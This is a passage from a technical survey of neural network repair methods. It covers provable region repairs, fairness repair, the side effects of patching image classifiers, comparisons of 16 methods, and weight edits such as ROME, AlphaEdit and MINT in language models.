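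2. It builds a support network g, which outputs 1 inside the region and falls to 0 within a short distance outside it.
3. It combines them into a patch, h = max(0, p + Kg − K) − max(0, −p + Kg − K), where K is at least as large as any value of p, ignoring signs. The repaired network outputs y + h.

Inside the region, g = 1, so h equals p. Further away, g = 0, so both terms of h are zero and the output is unchanged.

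Fu and Li give the correction as p = −½x₁ − ½x₂, but this breaks the rule at one corner. It lowers the output at (0.2, 0.4) from 0 to −0.3. The correction p = 0.25 − 1.25x₁ works at all four corners and is no larger at its maximum:

| Corner (x₁, x₂) | Output before | Correction | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | −0.375 | 1.125 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
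| (1, 1) | 3 | −1 | 2 |

The slip affects only the example, since the linear programme itself checks every corner.

Fu and Li prove that REASSURE is sound, meaning that the repaired region always meets the requirement, and complete, meaning that it always finds a patch. A patch always exists because the network is linear inside the region, so a linear correction can cancel the network's output and substitute any acceptable constant. They also prove that the repair is local. If g falls steeply enough, regions that do not touch the repaired one keep exactly the same outputs, and neighbouring regions that met the requirement still meet it.

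Because each patch is local, it may fix very little. When Chi and colleagues tested REASSURE on adversarial images for two fully connected digit classifiers, it corrected every listed image. But it corrected at most 11% of new adversarial images made from the same originals, probably because the linear region around an image is much smaller than the range of changes an attacker can make.

Repairing many regions also takes many patches. Fu and Li took about 2.5 seconds to repair 87 faulty regions in a network that advises aircraft. The repairs added an average of 66 parameters per region, or about 5,700 in total, to a network that originally had only about 3,000.

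For large image classifiers, the patch is attached to a late hidden layer, which has fewer dimensions. The listed images still get the right answer, but the locality guarantee now applies to that layer's activations instead of the input images. Two pictures that look quite different can produce similar activations there, so the patch may affect both.

### Bounds in place of corners

When a region has too many corners to check, an engineer can calculate limits on what the network could output anywhere in it. Interval bound propagation starts with the lowest and highest value of each input and calculates lower and upper limits for each neuron, one layer at a time. The limits always contain the true range, but they can be much too wide.

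Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, use an example in which x₁ is a protected feature, such as age, and can be anything from 0 to 8. The other input, x₂, lies between −1 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 6x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − 6x₂), y = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂

The answer is favourable if y is at least 0. Since y is 0.2 at (4, 0) but −0.6 at (8, 1), two people who count as similar under the requirement get different answers. Each hidden neuron can reach 14, so interval bounds guarantee only that y is at least −1.8. The actual minimum is −0.6, because h₁ reaches 14 only at x₂ = 1 and h₂ only at x₂ = −1, so they never reach it together.

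Symbolic bounds reduce this error by keeping each limit as a formula in the inputs. Here h₁ ≤ 0.7(x₁ + 6x₂) + 4.2 and h₂ ≤ 0.7(x₁ − 6x₂) + 4.2. When the two are added, x₂ cancels out, which leaves a limit of 19.6 on the sum. The tighter the bounds, the less a repair has to lower the two output weights to make every answer favourable:

| Bounds | Largest possible h₁ + h₂ | Total change to the output weights |
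|---|---|---|
| Interval | 28 | 0.129 |
| Symbolic | 19.6 | 0.098 |
| Exact | 16 | 0.075 |

All three patches are provably fair, but loose bounds force larger changes to rule out cases that cannot happen.

Ma and colleagues' method, PROF, repairs a network in two stages. It first trains every layer except the last to narrow the interval bounds, so that similar people produce similar activations. A small set of ordinary training examples helps preserve accuracy. This training gives no guarantee, so PROF then uses symbolic bounds to set up a mixed-integer linear programme for the last layer. This is a linear programme in which some variables are yes-or-no choices. For each listed person, one such variable determines whether all similar people get the favourable answer or all get the unfavourable one.

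The programme always has a solution, because a last layer whose weights are all zero gives everyone the same answer. PROF avoids this useless kind of fairness by minimising the change to the last layer.

Ma and colleagues tested repairs for 100 people in each of nine combinations of dataset and protected feature. Before the repair, 83 of these 900 cases (9.22%) had at least one similar person who would get a different answer. PROF reduced the number to zero, while CARE, the particle swarm method, left 30. Across the full datasets, PROF reduced the share of people with such a counterpart from 10.56% to 0.43%. Accuracy fell by 2.27 percentage points on average, about the same as for CARE. A PROF repair took 18 seconds, compared with 244 for CARE.

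Unlike the zero, which is proved, the 0.43% is only a measurement. Four tools that search for unfair cases still found some in many of the repaired networks, although the number of cases fell by 84% to 95% on average.

### PatchPro trains the proof

PatchPro, the method of Chi and colleagues, uses bounds to train patches that cover the whole neighbourhood of each listed image. The repaired network must be locally robust, meaning that no pixel change up to size r may alter the label. For each listed image, an indicator checks whether a new input lies within r of it. If so, a small patch network adds its output to that of the original network, whose weights never change.

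A verification tool called DeepPoly calculates an upper limit on how far any wrong label's score can exceed the correct label's score in the neighbourhood. PatchPro uses the amount by which this limit exceeds zero as the loss, and trains the patch to reduce it. When the loss reaches zero, no wrong label can outscore the correct one anywhere in the neighbourhood, so the repair is proved correct there.

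If ten passes of training are not enough, PatchPro splits each of the regions with the highest loss in half, because bounds are tighter on smaller regions, and trains again. It stops when it has proved the repair correct on every region. If it has not done so after 25 rounds, it returns a network without a guarantee.

PatchPro repaired three digit classifiers without reducing test accuracy, and proved the repair correct for every listed neighbourhood, up to 1,000 of them. It also repaired 35 aircraft collision-avoidance networks that all broke the same safety rule. These repairs took 21 seconds on average and used one patch as large as the original network.

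The digit result is less impressive than it sounds because a lookup table could meet the same guarantee. The indicator already identifies which listed image an input is close to, and all inputs close to the same image must get the same label, so the table would only have to return the label stored for that image. The patches' usefulness therefore depends mostly on how they affect other images, which PatchPro's proof does not cover.

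For those images, it activates the patches made for the same predicted label. Chi and colleagues tested this on two larger classifiers of small photographs, VGG19 and ResNet18. Under attack, the patched networks labeled 93.4% and 88.3% of the test images correctly, the same as their accuracy without an attack. But the method uses the label that the network gave each image before the attack to choose the patches. A network in use would receive only the altered image, whose predicted label the attack may already have changed. Chi and colleagues suggest using a separate detector in that case.

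### Repairing and searching for counterexamples

Another way to reach a guarantee over a region is to alternate point repair with verification:

1. Repair the network on the failing inputs found so far.
2. Use a verification tool to look for an input in the region that still breaks the requirement.
3. If there is none, stop, because the repair is proved. Otherwise add the counterexample to the list and repeat.

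The loop also ends if no patch can satisfy the current list, since no patch could then satisfy the whole region. But it may never end. For example, suppose a network outputs x + b, and its output should never exceed 0 for x between 0 and 1. Only b can change, and it starts at 0. If the verifier returns x = 0.5, the smallest repair sets b to −0.5. The next counterexample might be 0.75, then 0.875, and so on, each halfway between the previous one and 1. In that case the loop runs forever, even though b = −1 solves the problem.

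A verifier that always returned the worst violation would give x = 1 in the first round, and the loop would end after one repair. A safety margin also helps. If every repair has to push the output 0.01 below the limit, each new counterexample must be more than 0.01 above the last, so there can be at most about 100 counterexamples. With hundreds of inputs instead of one, the loop could still take far too many rounds to be practical.

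PRDNN does not need the loop because its repairs leave the linear regions in place, so it can list all the corners in advance. PatchPro replaces single counterexamples with smaller and smaller regions, but it needs its limit of 25 rounds for much the same reason.

### How hard is repair in general?

Wurm (September 2026) classified the difficulty of a general repair problem in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. The problem is to decide whether changing at most k of a network's parameters can make it meet a requirement over a whole region.

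Verifying a network with fixed weights is easier to describe than repairing one, because a single counterexample proves that the network fails. In repair, even a correct patch still has to be verified over the whole region, and proving that no patch exists means ruling out every possible patch.

Wurm's bound on the difficulty of finding a provably correct repair depends on which values the new parameters may take. If they come from a finite grid, as the numbers in a computer do, the problem belongs to a class called Σ₂ᵖ. Roughly, a computer could solve it by guessing the right patch and checking it with a perfect verifier. If the parameters can be any real numbers, Wurm can place the problem only in ∃∀ℝ, a class of questions about whether some real numbers satisfy a set of polynomial conditions for all values of others. The conditions are no longer linear because the unknown weights multiply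 unknown activations.

These results put an upper bound on how hard repair is. Wurm conjectures that repair is as hard as any problem in the two classes, but has not proved it. Repair is at least as hard as verification, because when k = 0 it means checking whether the original network meets the requirement. PRDNN solves its linear programmes efficiently because it addresses an easier problem, in which the engineer has picked the layer, the network has a second channel and the requirement can be reduced to a list of points.

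Wurm notes that repair tools usually search over real numbers and then round the result. A proof about the unrounded patch may not hold for the rounded one, as in the case of Δ₃ = 1.13, so an engineer should verify the network again in the form that will run.

### Outside the proof

A repair can meet its requirement and still severely damage the network's behavior on other inputs. Chi and colleagues found that PRDNN corrected all 500 listed violations in each of the 35 aircraft networks, but the repaired networks gave a different instruction from the original on an average of 88.8% of test inputs. REASSURE's figure was 85.1%, despite its locality theorem. On VGG19, APRNN corrected all 1,000 listed adversarial images in the harder test, but accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 93.4% to about 11%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing among the ten classes.

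An engineer can protect correct behaviour by adding it to the requirement, as with pictures B and C. But each addition makes the problem larger and may make it unsolvable. Nobody can specify all the behaviour worth keeping in an image classifier, because there is no precise description of every picture of a cat.

Network size limits proofs over regions much more than proofs at points. In Chi and colleagues' experiments on VGG19 and ResNet18, PRDNN repaired 200 images at a time but ran out of memory or exceeded the time limit of nearly three hours with 500. APRNN repaired 1,000. The proofs over regions covered small digit classifiers and networks with few inputs, such as those for aircraft and fairness. To repair VGG19 and ResNet18, PatchPro had to estimate from samples which activations each neighbourhood produces, and Chi and colleagues acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee.

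## How much working behaviour do repairs break?

Most repairs of image classifiers turn some right answers into wrong ones, and repairs that change only selected neurons tend to break more answers than they fix. A proof can guarantee that right answers stay right, but only for the inputs it covers. For other inputs, the best evidence comes from a comparison by You and colleagues, who tested 16 methods on the same five networks.

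### One weight, many answers

When Arachne repaired networks that mislabelled cats as dogs, the networks also began to misclassify some dogs they had classified correctly, because the two classes share activations. Shared activations also cause repairs to affect classes that the engineer did not intend to change.

Suppose an invented classifier labels a cat as a dog because the dog output is 0.9 higher than the cat output. The neuron's activation is 2 for this picture, so raising the weight by 0.5 adds 1 to the cat output and corrects the label. The same patch has these effects on other pictures:

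| Picture | Activation | Lead of the correct output over "cat" | Added to "cat" | Label after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | Dog |
| Dog 2 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | Dog |
| Dog 3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Cat (wrong) |
| Deer | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Cat (wrong) |

The patch moves the boundary between "cat" and every other class, so the network now misclassifies a deer image it previously classified correctly, even though the engineer only wanted to stop it confusing cats with dogs.

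An accurate classifier also has many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. Accuracy rises only if

repair rate × share of images that were wrong > negative flip rate

If a network is 90% accurate, a patch that fixes a tenth of its errors lowers accuracy when it causes new errors on more than 1% of all images. At 99% accuracy, the limit is 0.1%.

### Fifteen patches in a row

Damage that is hard to see after one patch can add up over several. In 2019, Sohn and colleagues simulated engineers patching a deployed classifier each time they discover a mistake. They fully trained a network on CIFAR-10, took 20 misclassified images from one half of the test set, and used Arachne to repair them one at a time, keeping each successful patch in place for the next attempt. They measured the damage on the other half of the test set, which had 5,000 images.

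Arachne repaired 15 of the 20 images. Accuracy on the training images fell from 100% to 98.9%, and accuracy on the 5,000 unseen images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, which is about 115 fewer correct images.

None of the successful patches broke any of the 200 training images that the search protected, but a sample of 200 is too small to detect such rare damage. The average patch broke about 0.07% of the training images. At that rate, only about one patch in seven would break one of 200 random images, even without protection.

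The patches had very different side effects. The tenth corrected a horse that the network had labelled a car. It also corrected more than 30 unseen horses but caused errors on some deer, and accuracy rose by 0.28 points. The eighteenth attempt corrected a deer labelled as a bird but disrupted predictions for many other classes, and accuracy fell by 0.64 points. Testing that patch on a separate set of images would have let an engineer reject it.

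Sohn and colleagues describe the decline as gradual, which is fair for 15 patches, but at the same rate the drop would be about 15 points after 100 patches. Later patches can also undo earlier ones. Fu and Li warn that this can lead to circular repair, in which an engineer keeps fixing faults that earlier fixes brought back. It is unclear whether the network still classified all 15 images correctly at the end of the CIFAR-10 experiment.

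### Sixteen methods on five networks

You and colleagues tested six model-level methods, two layer-level methods and eight neuron-level methods on these networks:

| Network | Images | Accuracy before repair | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97.9% | 5,000 |
| FaceNet | Faces (UTKFace) | 90.3% | 1,976 |
| VGG16 | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.2% | 5,000 |
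| ResNet18 | Colour and greyscale photographs (CIFAR-10S) | 65.5% | 10,000 |
| DenseNet-121 | Photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 71.7% | 25,000 |

The researchers used separate images to repair each network, choose the best repaired version and run the final test. Some earlier studies used test images for repair, which makes a method look better than it is. The researchers also ran every method three times on each network.

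Of the 80 combinations of method and network, 63 produced a result. Another ten were incompatible, for example because REASSURE needs at least three fully connected layers in a row. Two failed for technical reasons, and in the other five the method lowered accuracy by more than 10%, so the researchers left them out. These are the averages for the rest:

| Level of repair | Combinations | Repair rate | Relative change in accuracy | Negative flip rate |
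|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 25 | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Neuron | 32 | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |
| Layer | 6 | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |

The repair rates are shares of the original errors, while the negative flip rates are shares of all test images. If a network gets 100 of 1,000 test images wrong, a neuron-level method with the average rates fixes 7 of those errors and causes 17 new ones. The network then gets 110 images wrong, and its accuracy falls from 90% to 89%, close to the average loss in the table.

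The same calculation for model-level methods gives 15 fixed and 19 broken, also a loss, although their average accuracy rose slightly. The averages cover networks with very different numbers of errors. Fixing 15% of the errors raises accuracy by five points for the ResNet18 network but only 0.3 points for the digit classifier.

The methods fixed more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy in only 11 of the 63 combinations. Ten of these combinations used model-level methods, which change the whole network. Layer-level and neuron-level methods achieved this result once in 38 attempts.

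### What the averages leave out

All five combinations that the researchers excluded for large losses of accuracy involved model-level methods. If each had counted as a 10% loss, the smallest possible, the model-level average would have been about −1.5% instead of +0.17%. An engineer would notice such a loss and discard the network, so the published average is a fair guide to repairs that someone might use, but not to what happens when an engineer first tries one of these methods.

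HUDD, a method that retrains on representative failures, raised the accuracy of ResNet18 by about 5%. Without that result, the average change for model-level methods drops from a small gain to close to zero.

I-REPAIR and INNER caused almost three quarters of the negative flips among the eight neuron-level methods. Both adjust the selected neurons by training rather than search. The other six methods broke correct predictions on only about 0.7% of test images on average, partly because some of them changed very little.

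A repair method can avoid damage most easily by doing very little. Only three methods never lowered average accuracy on any network they could repair. GenMuNN, which randomly mutates suspicious weights and keeps the changes small, fixed nothing on four of the five networks. VeRe ran on only one network, where it fixed 0.5% of the errors. The third, FSGMix, is a model-level method that trains the network further on altered copies of the training images.

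Layer-level methods have the lowest negative flip rate for a similar reason. In two of their six results, 3M-DNN left the network's accuracy unchanged and produced no newly wrong answers, so it had not fixed anything either.

Editable Training is a model-level method that trains a network so that later edits disturb it less. On ResNet18, it fixed 36.5% of the errors, or about 12.6% of all test images, but caused errors on another 12.4% that the network had classified correctly. Accuracy hardly changed, even though the repair affected whether about a quarter of the images were classified correctly.

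### Search on a large network

Methods that search for new values fixed almost none of the errors on DenseNet-121, the largest of the five networks. Arachne ran for nearly eight hours and fixed 0.34% of them, or about 24 of some 7,000 misclassified images. It also made the network misclassify about 27 images it had classified correctly before.

Model-level methods also sometimes did poorly on larger networks. Apricot, which trains 20 extra networks to guide its changes, fixed more than 70% of the digit classifier's errors but only 2.6% of ResNet18's. Its failure on DenseNet-121 was one of the five excluded. Methods that train on added or specially selected images, such as FSGMix and HUDD, did better on larger networks and fixed more errors than the search methods without reducing accuracy.

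You et al. conclude that current methods suit small networks. This is probably right, but the five networks also differ in their images, number of classes and initial accuracy, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the decline comes from size. Repairing small and large versions of one network trained on the same images would help.

### Robustness and fairness

A repair can leave accuracy unchanged and still make a network easier to attack. You et al. measured how often adversarial changes to images turn right answers into wrong ones. On the digit classifier, Apricot reduced this rate by 70% and Editable Training by 80%. INNER raised it by 23%, and the attack then succeeded on 99.7% of images. But on VGG16, INNER reduced the rate by 11%, so an engineer can't predict this side effect from the choice of method alone.

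HUDD made every network easier to attack. The researchers suspect that it fits the network too closely to a small number of failing images. Its repair of ResNet18 shows how a gain in accuracy can hide other losses:

| Measure | Effect of HUDD on ResNet18 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5% better |
| Negative flip rate | 6.6% |
| Robustness to attack | 8.7% worse |
| Fairness between colour and greyscale images | 7.0% worse |

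Most methods had little effect on fairness, which the comparison measures as the gap between two groups in how often the network gives the favourable answer. The gap is calculated separately for cases where that answer is right and where it is wrong, then averaged. On the face classifier, where the groups differ in race, the gap was only about 2 percentage points before repair, so even large relative changes were small in absolute terms. INNER reduced it by 34%, to 1.3 points, and 3M-DNN increased it by 44%, to 2.9 points.

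No method was among the best on every measure.

### Faults that an edit can reverse

Some edits do almost no harm. Li and colleagues planted faults in vision models, imitating accidents that can happen when models are moved between systems. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 then looked for each fault and tried to undo it by editing the weights. It repaired 123 of 162 faulty models, and none of its edits lowered a model's score by more than 0.03 points. It left all 21 fault-free models unchanged.

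An edit that reverses such a fault restores the right answers for all inputs at once, so the engineer does not have to sacrifice accuracy on one class to improve another. After a correct diagnosis of the cause, the edit repaired the model in 115 of 124 runs. None of the 13 wrong diagnoses led to a repair.

Li and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Ropinski and Kranz in which agents edited image classifiers on request, for example to stop a classifier from confusing one class with another. Accuracy was three to four points lower after an edit.

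### Learning from the training history

Tokui and colleagues designed NeuRecover to break fewer right answers than Arachne. They assumed that a network should be easier to repair on images that it once classified correctly, so NeuRecover compares the final network with a version saved one pass through the training data earlier. It selects a weight if the weight meets three conditions:

- It changed a lot between the two versions.
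- It strongly affects images that the earlier version got right and the final one gets wrong.
- It does not strongly affect images that went from wrong to right.

A particle swarm then searches for new values, with two changes from Arachne. The fitness function uses the shares of images fixed and kept correct instead of the raw counts, so 200 protected images no longer outweigh a handful of failing ones just by being more numerous. NeuRecover also protects the correctly classified images with the largest losses, which are usually closest to the boundary between classes and so easiest to break.

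One test targeted cats labelled as dogs by a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10. The network made this mistake on about 339 of 10,000 test images. The percentages that Tokui and colleagues report correspond to roughly these numbers of images:

| Method | Targeted cats fixed | All images fixed | Images broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | 16 | 73 | 40 |
| Arachne | 113 | 202 | 301 |
| Retraining | 59 | 523 | 400 |

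NeuRecover made the network misclassify far fewer images it had previously classified correctly than the other methods did, but it fixed fewer than 5% of the mistakes it was supposed to correct. Retraining raised accuracy the most, but it also caused what the researchers call a shuffling effect, in which the network starts to classify many images of the same class correctly and many others incorrectly.

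NeuRecover's advantage over retraining was smaller when the goal was to fix any kind of error. It caused new errors on fewer images than retraining did in six of nine networks, but it raised accuracy in only two, while retraining raised it in all nine. The networks had not finished training, so retraining would probably have improved them even without new images.

NeuRecover's use of training history may do less to limit damage than its fitness function does. When Tokui and colleagues replaced that function with Arachne's, the share of correct answers broken by repair rose sharply on seven of nine networks. On the VGG16 network for CIFAR-10, it rose from 4.1% to 18.7%. Dropping the rule that protects weights behind newly correct images also increased the damage on seven networks, but usually by much less. Dropping the rule about weights that had changed a lot reduced the damage on four networks.

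### A ban on new errors

An engineer can forbid new errors among the protected images by giving any patch that causes one a fitness of zero. Fujitsu tried this in the trial by Nakagawa and colleagues with NeuRecoverLite, a method simplified from NeuRecover because nobody had saved the earlier versions of the network that NeuRecover needs. Half of the swarm starts from the original weights to make damage less likely.

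They tested 66 combinations of settings and ran each ten times. The result depended on which images they wanted to repair:

- For partly hidden cars, overall accuracy did not fall, but every patch broke some images that the network had previously got right.
- For front and rear views, they found patches that broke no images of this kind, with a small gain in accuracy.
- For front and rear views that were rare in training and became common later, they also avoided new errors, but the gain was even smaller.

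The researchers suspect that hidden cars were harder because cars can be covered in many different ways. A ban covering both training and test images left almost no repairs, and some settings avoided new errors by leaving the weights almost unchanged.

Raising the number of protected images from 500 to 1,000 unexpectedly led to more new errors, probably because of how the fitness function counts them. The function multiplies the share of protected images the network still gets right by a constant, 6 in this test. One new error among 500 images lowers the fitness by 6/500 = 0.012, but one among 1,000 lowers it by only 0.006. An engineer who doubles the number of protected images should also double the constant, or each new error will count half as much in the search.

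Even a patch that causes no new errors on the protected images may cause them on other images. Nakagawa and colleagues say that new errors on unknown data are inherently difficult to prevent, though customers may still value an assurance about the images they already have.

*Towards regression testing and regression-free update for deep learning systems* (2025) presents a technique that makes retraining less disruptive by keeping the updated network's neuron activations similar to those of the old one. On three sets of small images, it reduced the share of new errors from 1.53% to 0.69% on average when the two networks differed only in their random starting point. Limiting new errors is less strict than banning them completely, and it leaves more room to improve the network.

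### Letting the old network vote

Another remedy is to keep the original network and combine its answers with those of the repaired one. You and colleagues tried five ways of doing this. The simplest, soft voting, averages the probabilities that the two networks give each class:

| Picture | Original network | Repaired network | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog that the patch broke | Dog 80%, cat 20% | Dog 40%, cat 60% | Dog 60%, cat 40% | Right again |
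| Cat that the patch fixed | Dog 55%, cat 45% | Dog 20%, cat 80% | Dog 37.5%, cat 62.5% | Still fixed |
| Another cat that the patch fixed | Dog 90%, cat 10% | Dog 40%, cat 60% | Dog 65%, cat 35% | Wrong again |

Voting works when the original network is confident in its right answers and unsure about its wrong ones. If the original network is confidently wrong, voting cancels the repair.

In hard voting, each network votes for one class, and the more confident network breaks ties. With only two networks, every disagreement is a tie, so hard voting always uses the more confident network's prediction. The other three methods first estimate how much to trust each network. For example, temperature scaling uses labelled images to correct a network's confidence when it is too high.

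The researchers tested these methods on five repaired networks and describe the results for one, the face classifier after Apricot's repair. Voting reduced new errors, unfairness and the success of attacks, while accuracy stayed fairly high. They do not discuss how many of the original repairs survived, although losing some is the obvious drawback of including the faulty network in the vote.

Running two networks also takes about twice the computation. That may be acceptable for a small classifier on a server, but less so for one in a car. The faulty network has to stay in use permanently, so this arrangement would not suit someone who wants to remove a backdoor.

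Voting could also combine different repairs. You et al. found that Apricot and HybridRepair, a method that selects new images to label, fixed largely different errors, so using both might correct more errors than either alone.

### Why companies have not adopted repair

Companies have made little use of these methods. *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 developers about testing neural networks that keep changing. According to the later comparison of 16 methods, the interviews suggest two reasons for the limited use.

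Developers doubt that the methods work, because each paper uses its own datasets and procedures, and in some, the images used to test the repair are also used to make it. They also worry that researchers focus too much on correcting errors and overlook robustness, fairness and the answers that users already rely on. For example, doctors may know which cases a diagnostic system tends to get wrong. If an update moves the errors to other cases, the doctors may trust the system where it now fails, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall.

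The comparison gives both worries some support. Repair rates were modest under common conditions, and no method avoided every side effect.

Habits may also play a part. Yang and co-authors interviewed 18 computer vision practitioners and found that they generally do not rely on tools that might help them handle failures. The practitioners also overlooked certain kinds of failure, so they would not have looked for ways to repair them.

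Companies seem to want targeted repair. Tokui and colleagues held an informal workshop with practitioners from more than ten companies, and everyone agreed that repairing particular kinds of failure is important.

When keeping existing answers matters most, You et al. recommend layer-level methods such as REASSURE, or the neuron-level methods Arachne and VeRe. For large networks, they recommend FSGMix or DeepRepair, which train the whole network further on altered images.

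## Can language models be repaired neuron by neuron?

Changing one or two neurons can correct a single wrong word in a language model's output, but tests have given conflicting results on whether the correction carries over to similar prompts. The methods that make models less toxic change much larger parts of the network, such as a whole layer. The main experiments used open models with at most about 8 billion weights, which are small by 2026 standards.

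### Tens of thousands of possible outputs

A language model continues a text one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score and turns the scores into probabilities. CodeLlama-7B, a model that writes programs, chooses among 32,016 tokens, compared with ten classes for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next choice, so a patch that changes one token can change everything after it.

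If a language model writes "all" where a line of code needs "filter", an engineer can treat that step as a classification with one correct label. Toxic text has no single correct replacement, because thousands of polite continuations would be acceptable, and whether a word is insulting depends on the words around it. Researchers therefore use a separate classifier to score a text's toxicity, and count a repair as successful if the average score falls.

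Studies of neuron-level repair usually measure damage by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of 10% has a perplexity of 10. Perplexity is based on an average, so it can hide serious errors. If a patch lowers the probability of one correct token in every thousand from 90% to 0.01% and changes nothing else, perplexity rises by less than 1%, even though the model has lost an answer it used to give.

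### Neurons in a transformer

A transformer is a stack of blocks. Each token has a list of numbers, the hidden state, and every block adds something to it. The block's attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and its feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. If x is the input to the feed-forward layer and σ is an activation function, the layer adds

m = W_out · σ(W_in · x)

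Each neuron in this layer has a row in W_in, which determines when the neuron is active, and a column in W_out, which determines what it adds to the hidden state. If its activation is 2 and its column is (0.5, −1), it adds (1, −2).

GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 with about 1.5 billion weights, has 48 blocks with 6,400 of these neurons each, about 307,000 in total. At CARE's speed of about one neuron per second, scoring them all would take about three days. The actual time would be longer, because each run of this larger model takes much more time.

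### ROME's rank-one edit

In 2022, researchers showed that they could change a single fact in a language model by editing one matrix. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat W_out as a lookup table. The activations of the layer's neurons are the key, and what the layer adds to the hidden state is the value. Their method, ROME, edits a middle layer that they chose by causal tracing. To make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris instead of Seattle, it takes three steps:

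1. It runs the model on 50 short random texts that each end with "Space Needle" and averages the neurons' activations at the last token. This average is the key k.
2. It uses gradient steps to find a value v that would make the model answer "Paris". An extra term in the loss keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones.
3. It changes the matrix W = W_out so that the key k now produces the value v:

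W_new = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C records which neurons tend to be active together in a sample of Wikipedia text. Dividing by C shifts the change towards neurons that are seldom active on ordinary text.

In an invented example, a layer has two neurons with output weights (1, 0) and adds a single number. The fact to be changed has the key (1, 1), for which the layer gives 1 but should give 3. In ordinary text, the first neuron is active alone nine times as often as the second.

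| Edit | New weights | Edited fact | First neuron alone (was 1) | Second neuron alone (was 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without C | (2, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| With C | (1.2, 1.8) | 3 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Both edits insert the fact, but the second does less damage to the common case and more to the rare one.

In a test on GPT-2 XL with 10,000 question-and-answer records, the model edited with ROME gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary training of one layer did almost as well, at 99.6%. But on harder, deliberately false facts, Meng and colleagues found that ROME's edits carried over to rephrased questions without changing the answers about other subjects, while each rival method failed at one or the other.

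The edit has rank one, meaning that every row of the change is a multiple of the same list of numbers. But it generally alters every weight in the matrix, about 10 million in GPT-2 XL, so the repair is not limited to selected neurons.

### Thousands of edits

MEMIT, a successor to ROME, inserts thousands of facts into a language model by spreading the changes over several layers, but repeated batches of edits gradually disrupt the model's answers to unrelated questions.

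The method that *AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced tries to prevent this by removing the harmful part of each edit. It collects keys from text whose answers should stay the same and computes a matrix P that turns each of those keys into zero. Every edit Δ then becomes ΔP. For a preserved key k₀,

(W + ΔP)k₀ = Wk₀ + 0 = Wk₀

so the layer's output for that key does not change, however large the edit is. In the two-neuron example, if the layer has to preserve its output when the first neuron is active alone, the edit leaves the first weight at 1 and raises the second to 2. The edited fact then gives 3, and the preserved output stays at exactly 1.

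In the example, a second edit with the key (1, 2) could change only the second weight, which would undo the first edit. Real layers have thousands of neurons, so they have room for many more edits, but still a limited number. Ordinary text also produces a little activity in nearly every direction, so AlphaEdit has to treat directions with almost no activity as free.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the original experiments with 2,000 edits per model. The first score in the table is the share of edited facts for which the model prefers the new answer. The second measures how well the model keeps its answers about closely related subjects.

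| Model | New answers, before → after | Related facts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% → 99.3% | 89.5% → 69.0% |
| GPT-J 6B | 15.7% → 99.8% | 83.4% → 75.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% → 99.5% | 78.1% → 66.1% |

These results closely match the original ones. They also show that a method can lose 20 points on related facts despite a proof of preservation. The proof covers only the keys collected beforehand, and a subject that resembles an edited one probably has a key similar to that of the edited subject.

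Suresh and Hariharan then continued to 10,000 edits, testing the model after every thousand. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits, the largest number in the original study, and declined after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also lowered scores on general tests of reading and common sense, and affected when the models refused requests. AlphaEdit's advantage was less consistent on newer models, such as Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Phi-3. Suresh and Hariharan attribute this to differences in how those models are built.

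It is too harsh to say that ROME, the older method, has no explicit way to protect other facts. The version of ROME's formula used in that criticism leaves out the matrix C, which is there to protect them, although C only reduces the damage and doesn't rule it out.

### Faults without a replacement answer

ROME needs a subject, a question about it and a new answer. This doesn't suit a model that insults people, because an insult needn't involve a particular subject and has no single correct replacement. Researchers have dealt with this in three ways. Some repair only mistakes with a known correct token, as in computer code. Others train part of the model on many examples of better behaviour. FORGE, a method from 2026, searches for a suitable replacement for each toxic token.

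### One neuron per wrong token

MINT, which Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Patching*, developed for models that write code, comes closest to repair neuron by neuron. When the model predicts the wrong token, MINT does the following:

1. It scores the feed-forward neurons by multiplying activations by gradients, much as Arachne uses both, and keeps the ten with the highest scores.
2. It calculates the direction in which the hidden state has to move to favour the correct token over the wrong one. This comes from the output matrix, which converts hidden states into token scores, so it needs no search.
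3. It adds a multiple of this direction to each neuron's output weights in turn and measures how much the correct token gains.
4. It keeps the most useful patch and repeats the process until the model predicts the correct token. If five patched neurons are not enough, it restores the original weights.

Step 3 matters because the neurons that contribute most to a mistake are not always the best ones to change. Gu and colleagues explicitly distinguish between the two groups. In ordinary debugging, by contrast, the line that causes a bug is usually the one to correct.

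In one case, a model tried to compute a distance by calling "manhattan", a function that does not exist. After MINT repaired the model to use the correct name, "cityblock", the model also used that name when the prompt was worded differently, and it still called the right function for another kind of distance.

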